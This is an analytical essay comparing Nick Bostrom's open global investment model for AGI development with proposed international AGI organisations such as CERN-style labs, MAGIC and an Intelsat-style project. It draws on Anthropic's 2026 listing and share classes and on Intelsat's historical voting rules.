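# A new international AGI organisation or open private investment: feasibility, speed, security, funding and efficiency compared

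## The question and the five measures of comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Companies, most of them American, are the closest to building it, and many people doubt that companies should be the ones to do it. Some proposals would have several governments found a joint organisation to develop AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggested leaving the work to private companies instead, under government rules and with shares on sale to investors worldwide. He also named five measures for comparing the two approaches: political feasibility, time, security, funding and efficiency.

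### What counts as AGI, and why people dispute its ownership

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines it as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, at any level of expertise and more cheaply than those people. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some others use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, required only that AGI match the most capable humans on cognitive tasks, with no condition about cost.

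The choice of definition matters in practice because someone who thinks AGI is already here has little reason to wait years for a treaty organisation to build it. On MacAskill's definition there may still be time, though nobody can say how much. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser spoke to one researcher who dates AGI to the first large language models and to others who think today's systems still fall short. Hanna and Bender suspect that the definitions mostly suit the business interests of the people who offer them.

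Whoever controls AGI would decide who may use it, at what price, and whether to slow down when a system looks dangerous. Bostrom expects AGI to give the country that has it large military and economic advantages. MacAskill thinks countries with no part in its development risk, at worst, "total disempowerment". Countries start from very unequal positions. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

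Americans disagree among themselves too. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) collects press reports that President Trump spoke in the summer of 2026 of the US government taking stakes in AI companies, and that OpenAI offered the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Adam Thierer had already argued against central control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, wanted the state to be the referee rather than the main player, roughly the role Bostrom gives it.

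### The two kinds of proposal, and the other options

In the open global investment model (OGI), one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and investors from any country can buy in, including pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and even rival governments. The government of the country where a company is based (the host government) keeps its power to regulate and can stop a dangerous product. It also promises not to take the owners' property or control, either outright or through taxes and orders that have the same effect. Bostrom calls the version with a single leading company OGI-1 and the version with several competing companies OGI-N, and does not choose between them. He relies on property law because it is old and well tested, and because powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend it. In the preamble to an August 2025 version of his paper, he described OGI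 as "basically the status quo", or more exactly as a model that the status quo imperfectly approximates.

An international AGI organisation is a body that several governments found, fund and oversee in order to develop AGI. Its advocates usually model it on CERN or Intelsat. CERN is a European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network, was closer to a business. Its members invested, voted by share, earned returns and had outside companies build the satellites. MacAskill's plan follows Intelsat. Nine countries, led by the United States, would found the organisation, contract the technical work out to one or more AI companies, and ban frontier training runs (those at the highest level of capability) outside the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents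 the plan's core idea as giving the allies a real say over only a few major decisions. Companies and individuals could buy equity without votes. The plan is fairly close to OGI, since both take private money and leave the engineering to companies. The main difference is that governments hold the votes in MacAskill's plan, while shareholders hold them in Bostrom's.

Other versions leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the American and Chinese camps, can feasibly produce frontier models. European countries have agreed on a smaller step, a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models with initial funding of over €1 billion. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team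 up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Many calls for "international AI governance" propose rules or oversight for AI rather than a project to develop AGI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates developing and spreading the technology from making and enforcing rules, and sketches different institutions for each. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That body would oversee other people's models without building its own. It could exist alongside OGI, and Bostrom expressly leaves room for international bodies that set standards and monitor compliance.

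Three other options serve as background to the comparison. The present arrangement could continue, with some developers listed on stock exchanges, others privately held, and no special protection for foreign owners. The US government could take over development in a national project, which its supporters compare to the wartime Manhattan Project. Or the United Nations could run a global project. MacAskill accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate than the one he proposes and more likely to include China, but he thinks it less feasible and fears stalemate in the Security Council. Bostrom doubts that those now in power would accept a UN project, or that it could keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

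### The five measures

Near the end of his paper, Bostrom writes that anyone who proposes a new international organisation to manage AGI development should compare it with OGI in five ways. They should ask whether each is politically feasible, how long it would take to come to fruition, how well it could protect its information and operations, how easily it could raise money, and how efficiently it would probably work. He doesn't define these five measures there, and their ordinary meanings overlap, so each needs a definition.

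Political feasibility is the chance that the necessary parties would accept an arrangement and then keep to it. These parties include the host government, the other governments whose money or chips the project needs, and the AI companies and their staff and investors. Bostrom asks for a structure that attracts enough support "to be adopted in the first place" and that holds together while AI transforms the world. An agreement that the strongest member abandons once AGI is close would fail on this measure, even if it had been easy to reach.

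Time to fruition has two parts. The first is set-up time, which runs from the decision to create an arrangement until it can legally act. The second is the time it then needs to reach the technical frontier, which may be much longer. International talks on Intelsat, for example, began after an American law of August 1962. The founding members signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after the law, and the first satellite went up in 1965, but the system did not cover all continents until 1969, seven years after. For a new AGI laboratory, the second part could be decisive because the companies it had to catch would keep advancing.

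Security is the ability to keep secrets and protect the work. Informational security covers research insights, code and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Operational security covers people, buildings, data centres and plans, so it includes protection against sabotage as well as spying. None of the five measures, including security, directly covers whether the AI itself behaves safely.

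Funding is the ability to raise enough money and keep raising it, since each generation of models costs more than the last. Bostrom describes capital needs rising into the hundreds of billions of dollars. MacAskill, extrapolating from current trends, expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The source of the money also matters, because parliaments can cut budgets and investors want a return.

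Organisational efficiency is how much progress an organisation makes with the money, people and computing power it already has. A well-funded laboratory can be slow, for example if its members must approve every large purchase or insist on contracts for their own firms. This measure applies only once the organisation is running, so a project could take years to establish and then work very well, or start quickly and work badly.

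A change that helps on one measure can hurt on another. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan admitted thirty more countries before signing, the new members would bring capital, but their demands would make agreement slower. The United States preferred a small group in the Intelsat talks for the sake of speed. If the new members' nationals worked in the laboratory, foreign intelligence services would also have many more people to approach. OGI avoids part of this problem because shareholders can supply money without sending staff or joining the founding negotiations. But Bostrom points out that a stock-market listing brings disclosure duties, which could reveal sensitive information to competitors.

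### Comparing like with like

Any of these models can look good when compared with a bad enough version of its rival. Bostrom therefore wants OGI compared with "alternative models that have some realistic prospect of being implemented", not with a world in which all of humanity cooperates in perfect friendship. MacAskill likewise holds that whether an international project is desirable depends on the realistic alternatives.

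The rule applies to OGI as well. In its full form, OGI would have the United States welcome large Chinese shareholdings and limit its own power to nationalise. The US government already screens foreign investment and restricts exports of AI chips, so a realistic version has to allow for that. A fair comparison sets this compromised version against a similarly compromised international organisation, a small coalition led by the United States rather than one that includes all nations.

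Advocates of a joint project often concede that it is impossible today but say that a crisis might make it possible. Bostrom replies that the same crisis might also make a stronger form of OGI possible, in which rivals give up their own programmes to become shareholders. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the two would be equally feasible after a crisis, because, as Bostrom concedes, states might be more willing to give way to a joint organisation than to an American company.

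He also describes his comparison of OGI with the other models, in an appendix, as "a few brief and tentative remarks on some of the benefits" of OGI, and says that a full comparison is beyond the paper's scope. The appendix is mostly a list of advantages by the model's inventor, though it includes some points for the other side, such as the greater legitimacy and better tax position that an Intelsat-style body could offer countries other than the United States. MacAskill is also tentative in preferring an international project, and he worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power.

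### A published scoring of the models

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary first published on aisafety.info, goes further than Bostrom and scores the models in a table. The rows below are the ones closest to the five measures, plus four others that affect how to read them.

| | OGI-1 | OGI-N | Intelsat model | CERN model | Manhattan Project | Present arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
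| Openness of incumbents to it | Medium | Medium-high | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Set-up speed | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years | None |
| Difficulty of securing intellectual property | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Massive government funding | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptability of the framework | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Increased risk of government seizure | No | No | Hard to say | Yes | Yes | Baseline |
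| Concentration of power | Low | Very low | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Low |
| Who controls the project | Host government and lab leaders | Host government and lab leaders | Participating governments | UN or all governments | Host government | Lab leaders |

OGI does better than both international models on every row of the table that corresponds to one of the five measures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compilers started from Bostrom's opinions where he had given any, say they used their own judgement "in many places", and don't mark which entries are whose. The table has no row for organisational efficiency; the closest is adaptability.

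Some entries also break the rule of fair comparison. The CERN column assumes control by the UN or by all governments, although Bostrom says such a project could equally be one among Western allies. The "months" for OGI are plausible if all that happens is that companies widen their share ownership and officials make supportive statements. But protecting investors by treaty, which Bostrom would ideally like, would require states to negotiate, as they would to set up an international organisation. The "no" in the row on seizure means only that OGI doesn't add to the risk companies already face. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may prove more vulnerable to nationalisation than defence contractors, particularly if their profits become enormous while their products put people out of work.

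## How open investment would work, and how open AI companies are now

Bostrom describes an imaginary American company, "AGI Corp", with shareholders all over the world, to show how open global investment (OGI) could work. When he wrote this in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, so his design can now be compared with a real case.

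### An imaginary AGI company

AGI Corp trades on a stock exchange. It can be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Private individuals in the United States and abroad buy its shares, and sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) buy large blocks. If the company is not yet public, it structures its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, to spread ownership widely from the start.

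In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and Class C shares could go to key parties as founder shares. In a footnote, he suggests that the United States might use access to Class C shares in negotiations, for instance to get other countries to restrict their exports of AI chips.

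He chose these numbers only as an example, but they show how much such ratios matter. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 are Class A, nine are Class B and one is Class C. Class A would have 90 votes in total, Class B would have 90 and Class C would have 1,000. The holder of the Class C share would therefore get 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes.

Bostrom would encourage even rival governments and their citizens to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. If Chinese investors bought 20 of the Class A shares in the example above, they would receive a fifth of the profits and less than 2% of the votes. Ideally, he writes, both profits and votes would be widely distributed. But a company could fit much of his description while a few people controlled it.

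A Chinese stake of that size would also have to pass review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority one. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, may need special waivers.

He also hopes independent non-profits with a mission to benefit all of humanity will own a significant part of AGI Corp. Some might hold shares from before the listing, and philanthropists could buy more on the market. Governments, charities and religious organisations could hold shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own. The board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources for oversight.

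Foreign governments have some influence on AGI Corp even without shares. They can bar its products from their markets unless it follows their laws, and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. Bostrom adds that they could sue the company in American courts if it were a public benefit corporation and neglected its purpose. He also lists ways to make it hard for the US government to seize the company, including public pledges, treaties and data centres abroad.

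### One company or several

In OGI-1, the version with a single leading company, governments help AGI Corp get far ahead. They can give it subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from regulation, and can limit its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp can also buy its competitors, with the US government agreeing not to enforce antitrust law. The government could also require a licence for frontier development and issue only one. OGI-N, the version with several companies, drops all this favouritism and keeps the rest of the design.

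The case for a single company depends on how dangerous AGI is. A developer with a long lead can stop for some months while its staff test safeguards, but if competitors are close behind, the same pause might only hand the lead to someone less careful. Bostrom similarly argues that if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found signs of this pressure in the documents that Anthropic filed for its listing. As he reads them, the company will not pace its frontier development unless the whole industry does so. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its AI research.

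If AGI is more like an ordinary technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. It also leaves less power with any one firm. Investors who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in all of them.

Bostrom's claim that OGI "can be implemented immediately" is believable only for OGI-N. OGI-1 would require the US government to choose one company and then hold back or merge the others. Investors in the companies it passed over would have good reason to resist.

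### The reasons for the model

One of Bostrom's three reasons for OGI is that it relies on established property law. Company law has developed rules over a long time for when shareholders disagree or a board breaks its duties. A new international body would have to work out such rules while AGI was arriving.

Another reason is that wide ownership gives powerful people a financial stake in the project. Bostrom compares this with multinational companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts and bring in prominent local families as co-investors, who would then lose money if the government seized the infrastructure. Wide ownership also lets rival countries invest in the leading project when they might otherwise race against it or resent it. The profits would reach more people than those of a national project or a closely held company.

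Bostrom concedes that the participation available in 2025 was "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own programmes. He also concedes that countries with large holdings in American companies might still want their own AGI, because the United States could refuse to export the most capable systems. He thinks shares might make rivals' efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent, and might have a larger effect if everyone became convinced that racing was extremely dangerous.

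His remaining reason is that OGI is more realistic than nationalisation or an international organisation, because it requires less from the people who now run and fund AI companies and can begin before governments reach any agreement.

Bostrom also considers the argument that moving closer to the ideal has little point, because if AGI creates astronomical wealth, even a tiny indirect holding would make its owner rich, and one slightly generous billionaire could provide for everybody else. He answers that the wealth may never arrive on that scale, and that people also care about their position relative to others. A government nervous about AGI may also find a visible block of shares more reassuring than a theory about future abundance. He adds that voting shares would give people a peaceful way to take part in governing the company. This would be true only if the votes on sale could change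 a decision.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document that US regulators require before a company can sell shares to the public. It published a version on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, less than six months after the draft filing.

When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale. They were Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

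Small investors got an unusually large part of the offering. ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected up to 20% of the shares to go to individuals buying through ordinary brokers, when 5% to 10% is normal. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide based on the final prospectus, puts the result at less than 20%. But the IPO covered only roughly 8% of Anthropic's stock, so individuals who bought at the offer price own less than 2% of the company.

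Index funds will bring in many more people. If Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, a list of large companies on that exchange, funds that copy the list will buy its shares automatically. One of these funds holds about $457 billion. Savers will own a little of Anthropic without having decided to, and the fund managers will usually vote on their behalf. Bostrom notes that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American companies.

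### Which foreigners own shares

Bercea reports that Anthropic offered shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some countries of the European Economic Area. The other countries are all rich and on fairly good terms with Washington, and China is not among them. Once trading began, people elsewhere could buy the stock if they had access to an American exchange. Singapore was not on the list, but Lim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* that online brokers there said Anthropic was their most-traded stock on its first day.

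Several sovereign wealth funds had invested while the company was private:

- Singapore's GIC owned about 1% in October 2026, after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). It intends to stay invested, as CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported after the listing.
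- Temasek, also owned by the Singaporean state, and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the significant investors in a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, which GIC (2026) helped to lead.
- The Qatar Investment Authority took part in three rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, as Zawya reported.

This is close to what Bostrom described in 2025, when he thought large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a purchase if they offered good terms. It is still far from the full model. GIC holds 1%, while Bostrom would allow a single country 20%. These funds also belong to small, wealthy states that are not strategic rivals of the United States, whereas the investors OGI most needs to reassure have the least access.

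### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out their rights, and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) adds the numbers of board seats from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
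| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, such as a sale of the company, and elects the other three directors. The founders would win it by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public investor, pension fund and sovereign wealth fund with Class A shares voted against them. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes on general matters. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares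 do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing.

The trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to help keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, so foreign shareholders and foreign governments have no part in choosing them. The trust may have less power than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, and he expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left.

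In Bostrom's proposal, charitable non-profits would own shares, which would give them votes and profits to spend on people outside the company. Anthropic's trust fills only part of this role, because it chooses directors but has no claim on profits.

### Open to money, closed to control

Anthropic is now quite open to investment but gives investors almost no control over the company. How much this matters for OGI depends on which of its aims one considers.

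Sharing the profits and giving powerful people a reason to defend the company both require only that it be open to outside money, so non-voting shares work as well as voting ones. Amazon's 14.6% stake carries no votes, but Amazon would lose as much in a seizure as it would if it did. The stakes are still unevenly spread, since the two largest of these corporate holders are American and already have plenty of influence in Washington.

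Rival states are harder to reassure if foreign shareholders cannot vote. A government that fears AGI-powered weapons, or a ban on exports of the best models, is little safer when the share price rises. Bostrom says that foreign shareholders would have "at least some say" in how the company develops AGI and what it sells. At Anthropic they can vote for three of the seven directors, but the founders can outvote them in each of those elections.

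Closed control, however, is more realistic. Bostrom listed several reasons AI companies had stayed private, including the founders' fear of losing control and the danger from activist investors, who buy shares to force a change of strategy. To address these concerns, he suggested several classes of shares and special rules to protect the founders' position and the original mission, and Anthropic did much the same. Founders who had to give up control might never have listed their companies, which would also have reduced outsiders' access to the profits.

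Closed control may also sometimes be safer, because directors who don't have to please ordinary shareholders can delay a profitable model that looks dangerous. Few Americans would want a rival government to have a fifth of the votes on such a decision, and other countries may be similarly reluctant to leave it to seven founders in San Francisco. OGI can't fully satisfy both. Anthropic's listing is good evidence that a leading AI company can share its profits with investors around the world, but it gives no reason to think that such a company would give them control over its decisions.

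### Other AI companies

Anthropic is not an exception. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta were publicly traded long before, and Bostrom noted that a few people hold the controlling stakes in both. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also identifies the New York Times as a model for Anthropic's share structure.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO in June 2026, Lim reports. Investors can now own part of xAI, but only by also buying into a rocket and satellite business. OpenAI had also filed for a listing by June, and in late October Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was likely to come in 2027. Until then, most people can own part of OpenAI only indirectly, through listed companies that have invested in it.

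For OGI-N, several large listings matter more than any one, because they let investors spread their money across the possible winners. The companies have also begun to own parts of each other. Google competes with Anthropic in frontier models, rents computing power to it and holds more than an eighth of its stock. This gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to do well, which may make the race slightly less intense. It also means that counting companies overstates how many independent competitors there are.

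### The government's half of the model

Bostrom describes ownership as only half of the arrangement, with the other half being the rules that governments set. In his American example, the US government can block an unsafe product and can also stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards. It can also require vetting of technical staff to guard against spies.

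He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began to improve very fast, because officials need time to draft and test rules, and many of the decisions would be technical judgements that nobody had foreseen. He compares this to a military campaign, which commanders in the field have to direct because regulations can't. The company might therefore meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, or host government representatives on its premises. Another possibility is a permanent oversight board, and the most far-reaching option he mentions is a public-private partnership. Anthropic seems willing to accept some of this oversight, since Mowshowitz expects it to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

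The closest American equivalent so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

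Safety teams and auditors fit Bostrom's wish for stronger oversight inside the companies. The accord also covers most of the leading American developers, so no signatory has to take on the extra work while its main competitors avoid it. But a voluntary promise is much weaker than the legal power to stop a release, which Bostrom's model relies on when a company's own judgement fails.

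## How an international AGI organisation would be built and governed

Governments that own an AI developer can stop a release themselves, without relying on a company's promise. But they must first agree on who belongs to the organisation, how it makes decisions and who does the technical work.

Advocates have proposed four very different designs. Some want a jointly run laboratory like CERN. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Popa-Fabre and colleagues want a partnership of mid-sized economies. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, proposes what he calls "Intelsat for AGI".

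| | CERN-type laboratory | MAGIC | Mid-sized powers | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any group of governments | Open to all countries | Mid-sized economies only | Nine founders led by the US; others may join |
| Votes | One per country | Left open | Left open | In proportion to equity |
| Technical work | Its own laboratory | One secure facility of its own | A few shared facilities | AI companies under contract |
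| Frontier training elsewhere | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal in member countries without permission |
| Benefits | Knowledge, or use of the models | Discoveries and profits for all members | Rights to use the models | Profits on equity, some of them for cooperative non-members |

### A laboratory like CERN

CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The laboratory owns its accelerators and employs the people who run them, while most of the physicists who use them come from universities. An AGI laboratory of this type would hire its own researchers, buy its own chips and train its own models. Delegates from the member governments would approve its plans and budget.

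Popa-Fabre and colleagues suggest a version in which members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions. They acknowledge that no group of countries has yet developed frontier AI together.

A country that supplied most of the chips and money for AGI would probably object to giving every member an equal vote. According to Forethought, the US government kept the Intelsat talks out of the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

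CERN also publishes its results and has no commercial rivals. An AGI laboratory would have to keep secrets and compete with very rich companies for engineers. Forethought looked for another model partly because people will probably use AGI mainly for business rather than for science or war.

### MAGIC

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a model only after it is finished is too late, because it could gain dangerous abilities during training. They therefore want every advanced training run to be constantly supervised, with the means to abort it.

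Member states would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use. They would also monitor the supply of advanced chips and refuse to export chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Chips are much easier to monitor than ideas or data. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that such a limit might eventually stop working.

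Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, among the best in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. An organisation that started now would have a harder task because companies have since released far more capable models, and a ban on new training runs would not remove those from use.

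Any country could join, but few people would see the research. The scientists would work in one isolated facility in a neutral place and would vet their findings before sharing them, even with member countries. Members would share the benefits, which would probably begin with medical and scientific discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this centralisation could slow safety research, and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

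The proposal doesn't explain how members would vote. This is a serious gap in a plan for a monopoly, because somebody would have to decide when a proof of safety was good enough, and no competitor could show that the decision was wrong. The proposal also sets aside whether governments would accept the ban.

The MAGIC proposal cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol shows that nearly all countries can agree to ban a profitable technology. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent the safe alternative itself while the ban was in force.

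### A partnership of mid-sized powers

Popa-Fabre and colleagues would leave private companies free to compete. They think a country without frontier AI must either depend on American and Chinese models, which the supplier can withdraw or degrade, or use less AI and fall behind. Mid-sized countries could have models of their own by pooling their resources. Even a good second-rank model would give the partnership's members some independence and a stronger position in negotiations.

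The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member countries, to bring enough talented researchers together. Some computing could take place in national data centres. Governments would appoint and oversee the leaders but leave them free to run the organisation, so that it could act without waiting for every member to agree. Countries that didn't want full membership could take part as research partners. Popa-Fabre and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

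The partnership could start with public computers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 of the specialised chips that AI uses, and in late 2025 Popa-Fabre and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 each by 2027. In practice, the chips would have to come from American companies, so the United States would have some power over a partnership designed to do without it.

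The partnership would try to staff itself by bringing researchers home. Popa-Fabre and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who emigrated long ago and now work for American companies. Highly cited academics may also not know how to train a frontier model.

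The partnership would spend much less than the American companies and would depend on finding new methods. Popa-Fabre and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. Their results suggest that cheaper methods can work, but both are private companies, so the results are weaker evidence that an intergovernmental laboratory would find such methods.

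### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat's members paid for the satellite services they used. They received a return on their investment, free access to the technical information, and the right to own the ground stations that communicated with the satellites. A committee of members governed the system, and an American company, Comsat, managed it.

A member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls. The founders also counted very long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share further.

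The United States probably began with about 61% of the votes under the 1964 agreement, rather than the 60.1% Forethought gives. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its original share. Forethought also reports that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. A starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, while 61% could have fallen only to 50.6%.

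With this majority, the United States could block any decision, but it couldn't make important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision required another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, so the European countries together could delay such a decision but not block it.

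As Intelsat grew and new members took their full 17%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have shrunk from 8.5% to about 7.1%. If the requirement stayed at 8.5%, the United States would have needed the support of at least one more country besides those three. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously, so the voting rules may have mattered mainly because everyone knew who would win a vote.

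The US Congress provided for Comsat in a 1962 law. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the general public owned the rest. Six of its 15 directors represented those companies, six represented the public, and the US President appointed the other three. Comsat managed Intelsat and also cast the American votes in it, so it controlled most of the votes on the committee that supervised its own work.

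The other founders accepted this partly because the agreement was temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also created an assembly in which every country had one vote.

### Intelsat for AGI

The founding members MacAskill proposes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in making chips, to make China more likely to join later. He admits this small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say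 over AGI.

Contractors such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models, and the organisation would own them. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts that drawback so that the organisation would have a lead long enough to allow pauses.

A lead of that kind depends on holding others back. Under his draft treaty, members would need the organisation's permission for any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept inspection to show that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research. A non-member that respected the limit and didn't attack members would be "in good standing" and could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related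 trade with the members.

### Who would win a vote

In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity. The United States would have 52% and the eight other founders 15% together, just under 2% each on average. He reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population, so India would get about 1% and a tiny country about 0.03%. The organisation would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

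Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so if other countries bought all the shares on sale, the founders could pass a major decision on their own only if all nine agreed. The United States would need another 14.7% of the votes on top of its own 52%, close to the 12.5% it needed in Intelsat.

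The result could be very different if companies bought those shares. It would depend on whether shares without votes still counted towards the total.

| | Share of equity | Votes if all shares count towards the total | Votes if only voting shares count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
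| Companies | 23% | None | None |

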